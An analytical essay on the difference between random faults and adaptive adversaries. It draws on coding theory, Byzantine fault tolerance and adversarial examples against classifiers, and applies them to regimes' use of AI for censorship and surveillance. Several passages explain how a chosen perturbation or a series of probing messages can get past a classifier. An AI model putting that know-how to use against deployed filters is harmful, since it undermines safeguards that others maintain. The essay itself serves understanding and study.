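# Robustness to random disturbance versus robustness to adaptive adversaries

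## Random disturbance, adaptive opponents and the question about AI control

Robustness is the ability of a system to keep working when something disturbs it. The disturbance may be an accident, such as a storm hitting a bridge, a part wearing out, or a tired nurse pressing the wrong key on a hospital pump. It may also come from people who study how a system, such as a bank vault or a cipher, works and look for whatever its makers missed. A system can be excellent at surviving one kind of disturbance and poor at surviving the other, so a good record against accidents is weak evidence of how it will fare against opponents.

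The difference has recently become relevant to politics. Governments, especially authoritarian ones, now use artificial intelligence to watch and censor their populations. Scholars of these governments disagree about whether a dissident faces a machine with weaknesses that someone can find and keep exploiting, or an opponent that learns from each attempt. Results from coding theory, security engineering, machine learning and evolutionary biology bear on the disagreement.

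### Valves and windows

Suppose a water company has 10,000 valves of one make, and that in an average year 20 of them fail to close. An engineer can estimate that each valve has about a 0.2 per cent chance of failing next year, and order spares accordingly. Where a failure would be serious, she can fit two valves in a row. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same year is 0.2 per cent of 0.2 per cent, or four in a million. These estimates hold because corrosion does not change in response to the company's precautions.

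Suppose a house has ten windows, nine of them locked, and in twenty years nobody has broken in through the tenth. An owner who reasons like the valve engineer will conclude that the tenth window is safe, and this holds until a burglar walks round the house and tries the windows. After that, most burglaries will come through the tenth window. The twenty-year record doesn't help predict this, because it dates from before burglars knew the window was unlocked. If the owner then fits a lock, the burglar will turn to the back door.

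The valve failures are a *random disturbance*, meaning harm whose pattern does not depend on how anyone defends the system. The burglar is an *adaptive opponent*, someone who observes the defence and chooses the next move in response. A *flaw* is an input or situation in which a defence fails, whether or not anyone has found it, so the tenth window was a flaw during all twenty quiet years. A *probe* is one attempt by an opponent to learn whether something gets past the defence, such as trying a window. A *round* is one cycle in which one side changes its method and the other responds, as when the owner fits the lock and the burglar moves to the door.

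A *fixed defence* does not change after it meets its opponents, while the owners of an *adapting defence* change it in response to the attacks they have seen. *Assurance and Sustainability* (2020), a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on computer security, gives an example of each. Around 2010, manufacturers patched phones and laptops about once a month. They tested cars and medical devices exhaustively before sale and relied on that testing, because a patch required a physical recall. Once cars and medical devices went online, their makers had to start patching them as well.

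### Stationary, shifting and responsive patterns

It is better to distinguish three kinds of harm. One is predictable, and the other two both change but call for different remedies.

A pattern is *stationary* when its statistics stay the same over time, so that past frequencies predict future ones. The valve failures are stationary if they stay at about 20 a year.

A *shifting* pattern changes for reasons unrelated to the defence. For example, the valves may age. According to Anderson, the reliability of a new software system often improves for a while as engineers remove the most active bugs, stays level for some years, then declines as the code grows complicated and hard to maintain. The failure rate drifts in the same way whether or not the customer keeps backups, and a customer who continues to count failures can track it with a short delay.

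A *responsive* pattern of harm changes because the defence has changed or because an opponent has learned something about it. In a stationary pattern, the probability of a given harm arriving is the same at all times and under every defence. In a shifting pattern, that probability varies over time but doesn't depend on the defence. This suggests testing for a responsive pattern by changing only the defence and seeing whether the harm that arrives changes. A higher sea wall reduces the number of floods that get through but has no effect on the storms, whereas a lock on the tenth window changes what the burglars do.

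When a pattern shifts independently of the defence, it is usually enough to measure again and give recent data more weight. If opponents are responding to the defence, however, a new measurement shows how they reacted to the old one, and they can react again as soon as the owner changes it.

Real cases often involve both shift and adaptation. Anderson writes that in 2000 a testing laboratory might have required a high-security lock to resist picking for ten minutes but required nothing about bumping, which opens a lock by striking a specially cut key. By 2010 bumping tools were good enough to be a major threat. Bank vaults certified to resist attack for ten minutes now give way much sooner to a modern angle grinder. Angle grinders presumably improved to meet builders' needs, so that part of the change is a shift. Burglars who took up bumping because locks resisted picking were adapting to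 the locks. A laboratory that rewrote its test every few years would keep up with improvements in grinders but might still lag behind burglars' new methods.

Writers on AI and politics also conflate random disturbance with adaptive opposition. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that a regime's surveillance models can never keep up with "concept drift". In machine learning, that term covers any change over time in the relation a model has learned. They describe a narrower case, in which citizens invent new slang, change their routes and switch platforms because the authorities have begun to watch for the old signals. Frequent retraining is much less certain to work against such responses than against other kinds of drift.

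### Murphy and Satan

Security engineers contrast Murphy's computer with Satan's computer. *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995), by Anderson and Needham, is about cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages by which machines establish who is who and agree on secret keys. Researchers kept finding errors in well-known protocols years after publication, even though a typical protocol has only two to five messages. Anderson and Needham explained that the designer has to assume an enemy who controls the network and can alter any message. Such a network behaves like a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment", which they called Satan's computer. Murphy's computer, named after the law that whatever can go wrong will, is an ordinary computer that breaks down without malice. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in his foreword to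 *Security Engineering* (2001), stressed that an adversary keeps trying to make things fail in the worst way at the worst time.

In one of their cases, a large British bank wanted its cash machines to work at night, while its mainframes were busy with other processing. It therefore wrote each customer's PIN, in encrypted form, on the card's magnetic strip and gave the machines the key to check it. Nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A man with a card-encoding machine discovered that he could put someone else's account number on his own card and withdraw that person's money with his own PIN. He taught the trick to other criminals, who could then use it without having to find the flaw themselves. At least two trials followed, and the bad publicity forced the bank to move to fully online checking. Counting misread cards would not have warned the bank, because accidental damage to a strip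 would hardly ever have produced another customer's valid account number.

A clean record can also mislead for a long time. In 1994 the computer scientist Martín Abadi noticed that a protocol published in 1982 let the recipient of a message impersonate its sender. An attack on another protocol, which Needham had helped to design, was discovered only after seventeen years. Both protocols had been flawed from the start, even while the number of known attacks of these kinds was zero.

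In *Merging Paradigms of Survivability and Security*, McDermott, Kim and Froscher (2003) of the US Naval Research Laboratory made the same distinction more precisely. They personified accidents as "gremlins", which are ignorant and aimless, can strike any component at any time, and are usually independent in their effects on different components. Their "hard intruders" have skill, resources and a goal, and they tailor each attack to the defence's assumptions. If the defence is a set of duplicate machines, the intruder repeats the attack on every duplicate. The two valves in a row lose most of their value against such an intruder, because the four-in-a-million figure depended on the valves failing independently.

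The paper argues just as firmly that a system hardened against malice may be fragile under random disturbance, which people who work in security tend to forget. Security designers rely on a few carefully built components that intruders cannot reach, but access controls don't stop a fire or a failing chip from disabling those components.

Accidents can be a greater danger than malice. Infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein, are involved in accidents that kill thousands of Americans a year by Anderson's account, many of them because of confusing controls. The US Food and Drug Administration issued no advisories about the 300 or more models with such problems. But when hackers showed that they could change the dose on several models of one make over wifi, it told hospitals to stop using them, though nobody had died that way. Anderson finds this striking, and suggests that people may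 grasp intuitively why a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident gives little assurance if an opponent can arrange the inputs that trigger it. That intuition is sound, but it doesn't prevent the deaths caused by confusing controls.

In *AI safety mindset* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky described the extra difficulty by comparing a bridge builder, who has to find a design that stands, with a security engineer, who has to find one that withstands every attack opponents can think of. Even if all attacks so far have failed, that is only probabilistic evidence that the next one will. Coding theory can quantify the difference between random and adversarial disturbance.

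### The enemy knows the system

Designers should, by the standard answer, assume that the opponent knows how the system works. The Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a cipher in an 1883 survey of military cryptography. The second was that the system must not depend on secrecy and must cause no trouble if the enemy steals it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, gives the modern form: security must lie in the choice of key alone, and the designer should treat everything else as public knowledge.

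The rule tells the designer what to assume, but does not oblige anyone to publish a design. It has a practical basis, since enemies capture machines and bribe clerks, and users can replace a short key far more easily than a whole system. Petitcolas concludes more generally that any secret is a place where a system could break, so a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace. The rule makes the designer responsible for every flaw, including those that nobody has found. It would be pointless against accidents, because a storm does the same damage whether or not the blueprints are public.

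Systems that watch or censor people fit Kerckhoffs's rule poorly. Their operators usually keep the word lists, thresholds and trained models secret, and no part of these systems is as small and easy to replace as a key. When users work out what a filter lets through, the operator has to rewrite the list or retrain the model.

### What AI control covers

*AI control* here means a regime's use of AI to watch, sort, censor and coerce its population. (In AI safety research, the phrase means controlling AI systems themselves.) Such use by regimes now consists mostly of four activities.

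The most developed example is the filtering of speech. *The party's AI*, a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), reports that AI now does much of China's online censorship. Automated systems scan huge volumes of posts, flag likely violations and delete banned material within seconds. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell such systems to smaller companies, which are legally required to censor their own platforms. The study also reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for censors and found that the companies still rely on human reviewers for political and cultural judgement, though Ryan, Allen and colleagues expect that reliance to shrink.

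Face recognition is spreading quickly. Hong Kong's police announced in November 2026 that they would add it to the city's camera network to track suspects (Crow's Nest, *Hong Kong Police will add AI facial…*, 2026). An inspector must approve each search, and the police may keep the data for up to 180 days. Democracies use the technology too. Privacy International's *The 'Authoritarian Use of Technology'* (2026) lists Brazil and the United Kingdom among its examples of face recognition at protests.

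Flagging suspects is a harder task, although the same cameras may be used for it. Anastasopoulos and Lian judge AI to be good at confirming the identity of someone whose picture is already on file, but far less reliable at sifting millions of ordinary people for the few who might cause trouble. The two tasks can overlap in practice. For example, Indian police used face recognition to identify and arrest people on their way to protests, according to Anna's newsletter *The global net* (2026).

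Finally, censors classify network traffic. To reach blocked sites, people often use tools that encrypt the whole connection so that the censor cannot read it. The censor can still use a classifier to guess from the size, timing and opening bytes of the packets that a connection belongs to such a tool, and then cut it.

In all four activities, AI mainly monitors and sorts people, while humans do most of the coercing. Lian argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (2026) that "seeing is not enforcing", because the officials who carry out repression can shirk, defect or disobey. Automated policing and administration might later extend AI control to enforcement, and parts of this already exist. China's pandemic health codes used a colour on a phone to permit travel or order people to stay at home, and in 2022 officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to keep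 them from a protest. Ryan and colleagues found that Beijing is pressing courts to let AI recommend judgments and sentences.

### A target or an opponent

When a regime uses AI to control people, the regime is in the homeowner's position and the dissident is in the burglar's, looking for flaws in the defence. A flaw may be a slang word that the filter passes or a mask that defeats a camera. Dissidents can probe the filter by posting a message to see whether it stays up, but doing so can lead to arrest.

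The blank sheets of paper that Chinese protesters held up in November 2022 are a good example of a flaw in use. They expressed dissent without words, so a word filter alone would have had nothing to detect. But the authorities could still respond. As Anastasopoulos and Lian recount, they later detained or pressured some of those who had taken part, and suppressed public discussion of the protests. So it matters whether "the system" means one trained model, which stays the same until someone retrains it, or the model together with the reviewers, engineers and police who learn from its failures.

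Whether a defence is fixed or adaptive also depends on how often it changes compared with how long an attacker needs a flaw to last. A filter that its operator updates once a year is effectively fixed for someone who needs a code word to work for a week, but adaptive for a movement that has to organise for a decade. The question is whether AI control is, for dissidents, a fixed target with flaws to find or an opponent that learns. One view is that dissidents can find and share flaws faster than the regime can fix them. The rival view is that a dominant regime can stop the search by making probing too dangerous and fixing flaws too quickly for them to be of much use.

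## What an informed opponent can do that chance cannot

Both views of AI control assume a set of mathematical results about how much more harm an opponent can do than a random disturbance of the same size, such as the same number of flipped bits or the same amount of noise in a picture. The opponent can do anywhere from no more harm to several hundred times as much, depending mostly on how much it can see.

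### Voting among copies

Engineers who cannot make a part reliable enough often install three and use the majority answer. Suppose each part gives a wrong yes-or-no answer 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The majority is wrong only if at least two parts are wrong. The chance that a given pair is wrong and the third part is right is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99, and there are three possible pairs. Adding the one-in-a-million chance that all three are wrong gives the majority an error rate of about 0.03 per cent, or one in 3,400. Five parts would reduce it to about one in 100,000.

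Like the estimate for two valves in a row, these figures hold only if the units fail independently, and three copies of one program don't. An input that makes the program give the wrong answer does so on all three machines, so the vote is unanimous. A *common flaw*, which every copy shares, may hardly matter while inputs arrive by accident. If the input that triggers it turns up once in a billion, it adds almost nothing to the 0.03 per cent. But an opponent who has found that input can send it every time, and then the majority fails every time, however many copies there are.

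McDermott and colleagues extend the point to systems that switch to a different configuration when something goes wrong, since an intruder can switch as well. An intruder can also attack the operating system beneath the duplicated program instead. For some purposes, extra copies do harm. Three copies of a file protect it against loss, but a spy needs to read only one. If each copy has an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking, keeping three raises the chance of a leak to almost 3 per cent.

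The usual remedy is to make the copies different. In *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, Castro and Liskov (1999) describe how to run one service on several machines, some of which an attacker may control. They wrote that each machine should have its own version of the program and the operating system, its own root password and its own administrator, so that the machines fail independently under attack. Even that may not be enough, because programmers who work separately often make similar mistakes, according to a later commentary with the same title (2020). Some smaller Chinese platforms all rent one company's censorship filter and do not come close to meeting this standard.

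### Flipped bits

Coding theory quantifies the difference between random and adversarial errors. A sender turns a message into a longer string of zeros and ones, called the codeword. Some of the bits flip on the way, and the receiver must work out the message from what arrives. The *rate* of a code is the number of message bits per transmitted bit, so a lower rate means more extra bits. *Optimal Rate Code Constructions for Computationally Simple Channels* (Guruswami and Smith, 2010) describes two schools that date from the field's beginnings. Claude Shannon treated the errors as random, with known probabilities. Richard Hamming assumed only a limit on their number and let them fall in the worst possible places.

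Suppose first that each bit flips by chance, independently, with probability p. In a long string of n bits about pn will flip, and the number of likely patterns of flips is about 2^(nH(p)). Here H is the binary entropy function,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 0 when p is 0 and rises to 1 when p is one half. The receiver can tell codewords apart only if the strings that each is likely to turn into hardly overlap. There are 2^n strings in all, and each codeword takes up about 2^(nH(p)) of them, which leaves room for about 2^(n(1−H(p))) codewords. The best possible rate is therefore 1 − H(p), and Shannon proved that suitable codes come as close to it as one likes. When 20 per cent of the bits flip, H(0.2) is 0.72 and the rate is 0.28. A message of a million bits then takes about 3.6 million transmitted bits.

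Suppose an opponent flips the same 20 per cent of bits but chooses which ones. A codeword has 1,000 bits, and another codeword differs from it in 300 places. The receiver may mistake one for the other if at least 150 of those 300 places flip. Random flips hit about 60 of them, and the chance that they hit at least 150 is below one in a billion billion billion. The opponent can flip 200 bits, which is enough to hit 150 of those places deliberately.

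Protection against an opponent depends on the distance between codewords, which is the number of places in which they differ. If every pair differs in at least d places, the receiver can correct up to (d − 1)/2 errors, because the received string is still closer to the right codeword than to any other. To correct the errors when an opponent flips any 20 per cent of the places, a code needs every pair of codewords to differ in more than 40 per cent of their places. A code for random noise can include pairs that are much closer.

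In the 1950s Edgar Gilbert and Rom Varshamov showed how many codewords will always fit. Their procedure picks any string as a codeword, crosses out every string that differs from it in fewer than 40 per cent of places, and repeats this with the remaining strings until none are left. Each choice crosses out at most about 2^(nH(0.4)) strings, so this yields at least about 2^(n(1−H(0.4))) codewords. The rate is therefore 1 − H(0.4), or about 0.03, which is Shannon's formula with the share of flips doubled. *A Θ(n)-Multiplicative Improvement of the Gilbert-Varshamov Bound for Linear and Quantum Codes* (Yuan and Zhu, 2026) reports that this is still the best known guarantee for long binary codes. The paper's own improvement affects only codes of finite length.

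Better codes may exist, but a 1977 result limits how much better they can be. For codewords that differ in a share δ of their places, the rate is at most H(½ − √(δ(1 − δ))), which is 0.08 at δ = 0.4. *Linear Programming Bounds for Almost-Balanced Binary Codes* (2021) gives the formula. The true ceiling may be lower, since OpenAI and then other researchers improved a companion limit from 1977 in 2026, according to *The half-rate linear programming bound for binary codes is 1/2-1/π* (2026). The million-bit message needs at least 12 million transmitted bits, and 34 million are enough, compared with 3.6 million when the flips are random.

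If an opponent can flip 25 per cent of the bits, no code has a positive rate when the receiver must name a single message. Any large collection of strings contains two that differ in about half their places or fewer, so the opponent can put the received string midway between them, and the receiver cannot tell which was sent. If the flips are random, a rate of up to 0.19 is still possible at 25 per cent and up to 0.12 at 30 per cent.

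Guruswami and Smith proved that an opponent who can flip more than 25 per cent of the bits can prevent reliable decoding while seeing each bit only as it passes and remembering none of them. The opponent picks a decoy codeword in advance. Wherever the passing bit differs from the decoy's, which happens in about half of all places, the opponent flips it half the time. The string that arrives is then about equally far from the real codeword and the decoy, so the receiver cannot tell which one the sender used.

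Some kinds of damage are no worse when an opponent chooses where to inflict them. Chen, Jaggi and Langberg (2014), in *A characterization of the capacity of online (causal) binary channels*, mention the case of erasures, in which a symbol visibly disappears instead of changing into another. When the symbols come from a large enough alphabet, an opponent who picks which ones to erase does no more damage than chance. Reed–Solomon codes achieve this because the receiver can rebuild the message from any sufficiently large set of surviving symbols.

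Preparing for an opponent also protects against wrong assumptions about chance. Guruswami and Smith observe that some codes that come close to Shannon's limit when errors are independent "fail miserably" when errors arrive in long bursts, which a scratch on a disc can cause. A code that can correct flips in any 20 per cent of the bits will also correct bursts that flip up to that many.

### Machines that crash and machines that lie

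Voting requires a reliable vote counter, but computers that have to agree by sending one another messages don't have one. Suppose several machines keep copies of a bank account and must agree on which of two withdrawals came first. Some may crash, and others may send false messages. Sending false messages is called a Byzantine failure, whether the cause is an intruder or a damaged chip.

In a partly synchronous network, message delays have a limit, but either the limit or the time when it starts to hold is unknown. A machine that has not answered may therefore have crashed or may just be slow. In *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988), Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer showed that 2f + 1 machines can still reach agreement in such a network if f of them crash, but that 3f + 1 are needed if f of them may send false messages.

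Tolerating f crashes requires 2f + 1 machines. Since f machines may have crashed, the others must be able to decide without them. With only 2f machines, a network delay could split them into two halves of f. Each half would treat the other as crashed, and the two could reach different decisions. With 2f + 1 machines, any group that decides has at least f + 1 members, so any two such groups share a machine. That machine may crash but doesn't send conflicting messages, so it will not have supported two different decisions.

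If some machines can lie, the machine that two majorities have in common could be one that lies. Suppose that C lies, and that messages between the other two machines, A and B, are delayed. C supports one order of the withdrawals in its messages to A and the opposite order in its messages to B. A and B each now have the agreement of two machines out of three, and each must proceed without the third because it might have crashed, so their records contradict each other. With four machines, of which at most one lies, each decision needs the agreement of three. Any two groups of three share at least two machines, so at least one shared machine is honest. In general, if up to f of n machines lie, any two groups of n − f machines share at least n − 2f. This overlap must be greater than f to guarantee that it includes an honest machine, so n must be greater than 3f.

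Digital signatures, which prevent a machine from forging messages in another's name, do not lower the requirement here, because C can sign both of its contradictory statements and A and B may be unable to compare them in time. If the network guarantees prompt delivery, A and B can compare the statements, so the honest machines can agree no matter how many of the others lie. *Minimal Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Veronese, Correia and colleagues) lowers the requirement in another way, by giving each machine a small trusted component with a counter and a signing function that puts a fresh number on every statement. A machine can then no longer make two different statements under the same number, and 2f + 1 machines are enough again.

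Some attacks on these systems delay messages without falsifying any. Castro and Liskov point out that several earlier designs assumed messages would arrive on time. An attacker could therefore slow down honest machines until the others classed them as faulty and expelled them, which is generally easier than taking over a machine. Accidents also delay messages, but the delays don't consistently fall on the honest machines.

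In this setting, protection against machines that send false messages takes about 50 per cent more machines, for example 31 instead of 21 to withstand ten faults. It need not slow the system much either. Castro and Liskov's file service ran only 3 per cent slower than an ordinary one without copies. The overhead is much smaller than in coding, but the protection holds only if at most f machines send false messages, and a shared flaw can make every machine do so at once. McDermott and colleagues conclude that the Byzantine model, although it allows for arbitrary behaviour, describes accidents more accurately than it describes skilled intruders.

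### One direction among 150,528

Programs that recognise faces or sort messages usually turn each item into a long list of numbers. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size in research, becomes 150,528 numbers, or a point in a space with that many dimensions. In such spaces, a deliberately chosen change can be hundreds of times smaller than a random change that has the same effect.

A filter might add up 10,000 numbers and block an item if the total is above a threshold. If an item's total is 100 above the threshold, an opponent can get it through by subtracting 0.01 from every number. This change has length 1, measured as the square root of the sum of the squares. A random change might instead move every number by the same amount s, up or down at the toss of a coin. Most of these moves cancel, so the total typically shifts by only 100 times s. Shifting it by 100 therefore takes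 an s of about 1, which gives the random change a length of about 100. This is about 100 times the length of the opponent's change, a ratio equal to the square root of how many numbers the filter adds up.

The same reasoning applies to any linear classifier, which multiplies each number in its input x by a weight, sums the products, adds a constant b and decides by whether the total, w·x + b, is positive. The nearest point at which the decision changes is at a distance r = |w·x + b| / |w|, in the direction of w or directly opposite, where w is the list of weights and |w| is its Euclidean length. Along a line at an angle θ to w, the boundary is r / |cos θ| away. For any direction in d dimensions, the squared cosines of its angles with d perpendicular axes add up to 1. If w lies along one of those axes and the direction is random, the squared cosine of the angle between them is 1/d on average,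 so a typical cosine is about 1/√d in size. A random change must therefore be about √d times as long as the best chosen one to change the decision, or about 388 times as long for a picture of 150,528 numbers.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved a precise version of this in *Robustness of classifiers* and extended it to classifiers with slightly curved boundaries. Their estimates also fitted the neural networks they tested. The figure of 388 is an order-of-magnitude estimate, because a single random direction can point mostly towards the boundary or almost along it.

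They also examined an opponent who can change the input freely, but only within m randomly chosen dimensions. The shortest successful change is then about √(d/m) times the minimum. An opponent confined to a random 1 per cent of the dimensions needs a change only about ten times the minimum, so someone with very little control over an input may still be far more dangerous than noise.

### Is the difference only one of degree?

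All these comparisons give chance and the opponent the same means at one moment. But random disturbances act over a longer time, and some safety engineers think that every possible disturbance eventually occurs by chance. Kevin Driscoll took this view in *The Intertwining of Safety and Security* (2016), a message from a Honeywell address to a mailing list of safety specialists. For systems that may fail no more than about once in ten million hours, he argued, "Murphy is indistinguishable from Satan", because nature can also produce the worst that a human attacker could do. In his view, a system that meets that standard will already withstand attacks on its safety, and if it doesn't, the claim of safety was false even without attackers. He made an exception for coordinated attacks on independent components.

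A filter that handles 1,000 messages a second will meet a one-in-a-billion input by chance about every twelve days, so its designer cannot assume that only an enemy would send one. Chris Johnson, a computer scientist at the University of Glasgow, objected that attackers also search for weaknesses repeatedly and systematically, and that Murphy would have to be "very persistent and energetic" to do the same. Driscoll replied that he had seen complicated three-way Byzantine failures happen several times a minute.

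That answer is a warning to people who underrate accidents, but it doesn't refute Johnson's objection. A program might fail only on one particular sequence of twelve letters. If 1,000 random sequences arrive every second, the right one will turn up about once in three million years. The program is then more than two thousand times safer than Driscoll's standard demands, yet it fails at the first attempt by anyone who knows the sequence. Only one component is involved, so his exception doesn't cover the case. A designer might find the flaw by searching for it as an attacker would, but not by measuring how often the program fails. The exception is also large, because it excludes the 0.03 per cent of the voting example and every other figure that engineers get by multiplying the failure rates of separate parts.

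*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) uses geometry to draw a closer connection between errors under random noise and adversarial errors. The paper studies image classifiers under Gaussian noise, which shifts every number in a picture by an independent random amount with standard deviation σ. If a linear classifier misreads a share μ of the noisy versions of a picture, the nearest error lies exactly −σΦ⁻¹(μ) from the clean picture, where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. This is because only the part of the noise perpendicular to the decision boundary can change the decision, and the noise in any single direction is normally distributed with standard deviation σ.

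In one example, each picture consists of 3,072 numbers, the noise has a standard deviation (σ) of 0.1, and the classifier errs on 1 per cent of noisy versions. Those versions typically lie about 5.5 away from the original, while the nearest error is 0.23 away, more than twenty times closer.

For a classifier of any shape, at least half of the noisy versions of a picture must lie within the same distance, −σΦ⁻¹(μ), of an error. This limit does not apply to the clean picture, but when Ford and colleagues tested neural networks, they found that clean pictures roughly followed the linear formula as well. One network misclassified 0.1 per cent of the noisy versions of a picture as a miniature poodle. The formula predicted that the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.246, and a deliberate search found one at 0.189.

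This is the best evidence that the difference is one of degree. Noise and opponents expose the same flaws. An error rate under noise measures how much of the surrounding space the flaws fill, while an opponent looks for the nearest one. Ford and colleagues also tested several published defences that other researchers had shown to be worthless against chosen changes, and found that these defences had not reduced errors under noise either. They recommend testing any new defence against noise as an easy check.

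But even a very large cut in the error rate μ gains the defender little distance. If engineers cut μ from 1 per cent to one in a billion, a ten-million-fold improvement, the limit rises only from 2.3σ to 6σ. In a picture of 150,528 numbers, the noise has a typical length of 388σ, so the opponent still needs a change less than a sixtieth as long. Doubling the limit again, to 12σ, would take an error rate of about 10⁻³³. Nobody could verify that rate, since confirming even one in a billion by counting would take about three billion noisy pictures without an error.

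Training a network to resist an opponent doesn't always protect it from accidental disturbance. Ford and colleagues found that a network trained on pictures altered to fool it was better than an ordinary one at reading noisy or blurred pictures, but on pictures with severely altered contrast its accuracy was 55 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the ordinary network. Errors caused by accidents and errors caused by an opponent may have the same origin, but a defender who nearly eliminates the first kind can remain about as exposed to an opponent as before.

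### Randomness that the opponent cannot see

Coding theory also has a remedy if the sender and receiver share a secret random order for the bits and a secret random string of zeros and ones. The sender shuffles the codeword into the secret order, then flips each bit where the string has a one. The receiver undoes both steps. An opponent who sees every transmitted bit sees a string that looks random, and can still flip any 20 per cent of it. But once the receiver restores the order, those flips are scattered over the codeword as if by chance.

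Both parts of the secret are necessary, because with the shuffle alone the opponent could still see which bits were ones and flip only those. With both, as Guruswami and Smith explain, the sender can again use rates close to 1 − H(p). If the opponent flips 20 per cent of the bits, the secret raises the rate from below 0.08 to 0.28, and at 30 per cent it raises the rate from zero to 0.12.

A much shorter secret can be enough. Even against an informed opponent, codes with rates close to 1 − H(p) exist if the receiver may answer with a short list of messages that includes the correct one. If the sender has added a tag computed from the message and a secret key, the receiver can check which message on the list fits the tag.

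Chen and colleagues determined the best rate against a partly informed opponent, who sees each bit as it passes and all earlier bits, but not later ones. They compared this rate with the results for better and worse informed opponents. The table gives figures calculated from their formulas and from the limits above.

| What the opponent sees | Best rate with 20% of bits flipped | Best rate with 30% flipped |
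|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random flips) | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| The code, but none of the transmitted bits | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| The transmitted bits, after a delay | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Each bit as it passes and all earlier ones | 0.18 | 0 |
| The whole codeword in advance | 0.03 to 0.08 | 0 |
| The whole codeword, scrambled with a secret | 0.28 | 0.12 |

The opponent has the same number of flips in every row, so in this setting any harm beyond that of noise comes from what the opponent knows. An opponent who knows the code but cannot see what the sender transmits does no more harm than noise, as long as the sender makes some random choices in encoding. Seeing the bits late doesn't help, even when the delay is a small fraction of the codeword. Chen and colleagues infer that the opponent needs to know the bit currently being sent.

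A defence can work without hiding anything from the opponent. In the agreement problem, the liar gains from being able to tell different machines different things, and the trusted counter takes away that ability. Adding randomness, meanwhile, does not always help. Ford and colleagues list among the failed defences one that resizes and pads each picture at random before classifying it. An opponent who can't predict the draw may still find a change that works for most draws, just as an opponent confined to a random 1 per cent of dimensions still finds a fairly short change.

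On some channels, nothing gets through reliably unless the sender and receiver share randomness, and a modest amount is enough to raise the rate to its maximum, according to *The Arbitrarily Varying Wiretap Channel* (2015). But *Classical-Quantum Arbitrarily Varying Wiretap Channel* (2017) proves that, for a family of quantum channels, if a jammer learns the shared randomness, the rate falls back to what it would have been without any.

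A regime that censors messages can also randomize its checks. Suppose human reviewers read a random tenth of the messages that its filter lets through. Someone who posts twenty forbidden messages of a kind that the filter misses then has only a 12 per cent chance that no reviewer sees any of them, and knowing the filter perfectly doesn't improve those odds. A dissident who has never seen the filter can at first do little better than chance against it, and has to learn how it works by sending test messages. The number needed depends on how much each one reveals. If a linear filter with d weights returned its exact score, d + 1 well-chosen messages would be enough to calculate every weight. A filter that only passes or deletes messages reveals at most one bit per message.

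## The view that AI control is an exploitable target

Anastasopoulos and Lian make the fullest case that AI control has lasting weaknesses that people can exploit. They accept that AI helps a regime filter predictable content and sort leads for human reviewers, but they expect it to keep having trouble picking out unknown dissidents from a whole population, however much the technology improves. Every detector needs a threshold, and because dissidents are rare, most of the people it flags will be harmless. Citizens also change their behaviour once they know what the authorities are watching, and officials distort the data. If all this is right, dissidents don't have to defeat the whole system, because it will always miss some of them, and any attempt to miss fewer will anger many other people.

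### Setting the threshold

A detector gives each person or message a risk score, and someone has to decide how high a score must be before the authorities act. A low threshold catches more opponents but also more harmless people, who learn that obedience doesn't keep them safe. Raising it lets more opponents through and may give the rulers a false sense of calm. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma.

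Their main example is China's Health Code, the pandemic system of coloured phone codes. Some people whose codes turned red went into quarantine with no clear explanation or workable way to appeal. In March 2020 the Chinese outlet Jiemian News attributed some of these cases to errors in a phone company's location data.

Local officials enforced strict rules for nearly three years. After protests in several cities in November 2022, Beijing announced on 7 December the broadest easing since the pandemic began, and senior officials began to stress that the virus had weakened. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this pattern "threshold whiplash", in which the authorities tighten control around sensitive moments, then loosen it abruptly and use propaganda to repair the damage.

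The episode is good evidence that applying a crude threshold to everyone can build up anger, but it is weaker evidence about AI used to find dissidents. The Health Code was meant to find people at risk of infection, and many people would have hated the lockdowns even if every code had been correct. Anastasopoulos and Lian also list economic and administrative strain among the reasons for the reversal. And Beijing relaxed the health rules while tightening political control, so it could evidently adjust the two separately.

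They also observe that since March 2022, large Chinese platforms have had to file details of their recommendation algorithms in a national registry and update the filing when the system changes. Major updates can trigger a security review. This gives Beijing more control over the platforms, but it may also slow their response to a new form of evasion, so dissidents may face a more fixed defence.

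### The arithmetic of rare opponents

Suppose 100 of a city's million inhabitants oppose the regime, and a test correctly classifies 99 per cent of opponents and 99 per cent of everyone else. It flags 99 of the 100 opponents, but also 9,999 of the other 999,900 people. Fewer than one in a hundred of the 10,098 people flagged are opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian use a similar example and conclude that no amount of processing power would change this result.

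The police can, however, test the flagged people again. If the second test is just as accurate and its errors are independent of the first's, it will flag about 98 of the 99 opponents and only 100 of the 9,999 others. A third such test would leave about 97 opponents and one harmless person. Each positive result multiplies the odds that someone is an opponent by 0.99/0.01, or 99, so the odds rise from 1:9,999 before testing to about 1:101 after the first test, 1:1 after the second and 97:1 after the third.

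The two tests are as hard to make independent as the duplicate machines were. Both may use the same phone records, for example, and someone who lives beside a square where protesters gather will look suspicious in both. Suppose that a fifth of the 9,999 false alarms have a cause that also produces a false alarm in the second test. About 2,080 harmless people then remain suspects along with the 98 opponents, so fewer than one suspect in twenty is an opponent.

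Follow-up also takes time. If an officer needs half an hour for each flagged person, one scan of the city creates about 5,000 hours of work, which three officers could do in a year. A daily scan that flagged different people each time would need about 1,100 officers. But if it kept flagging the same harmless people, the police could clear them once and ignore later alerts. The regime therefore loses little time to mistakes that persist from scan to scan, but much more to mistakes that two tests share.

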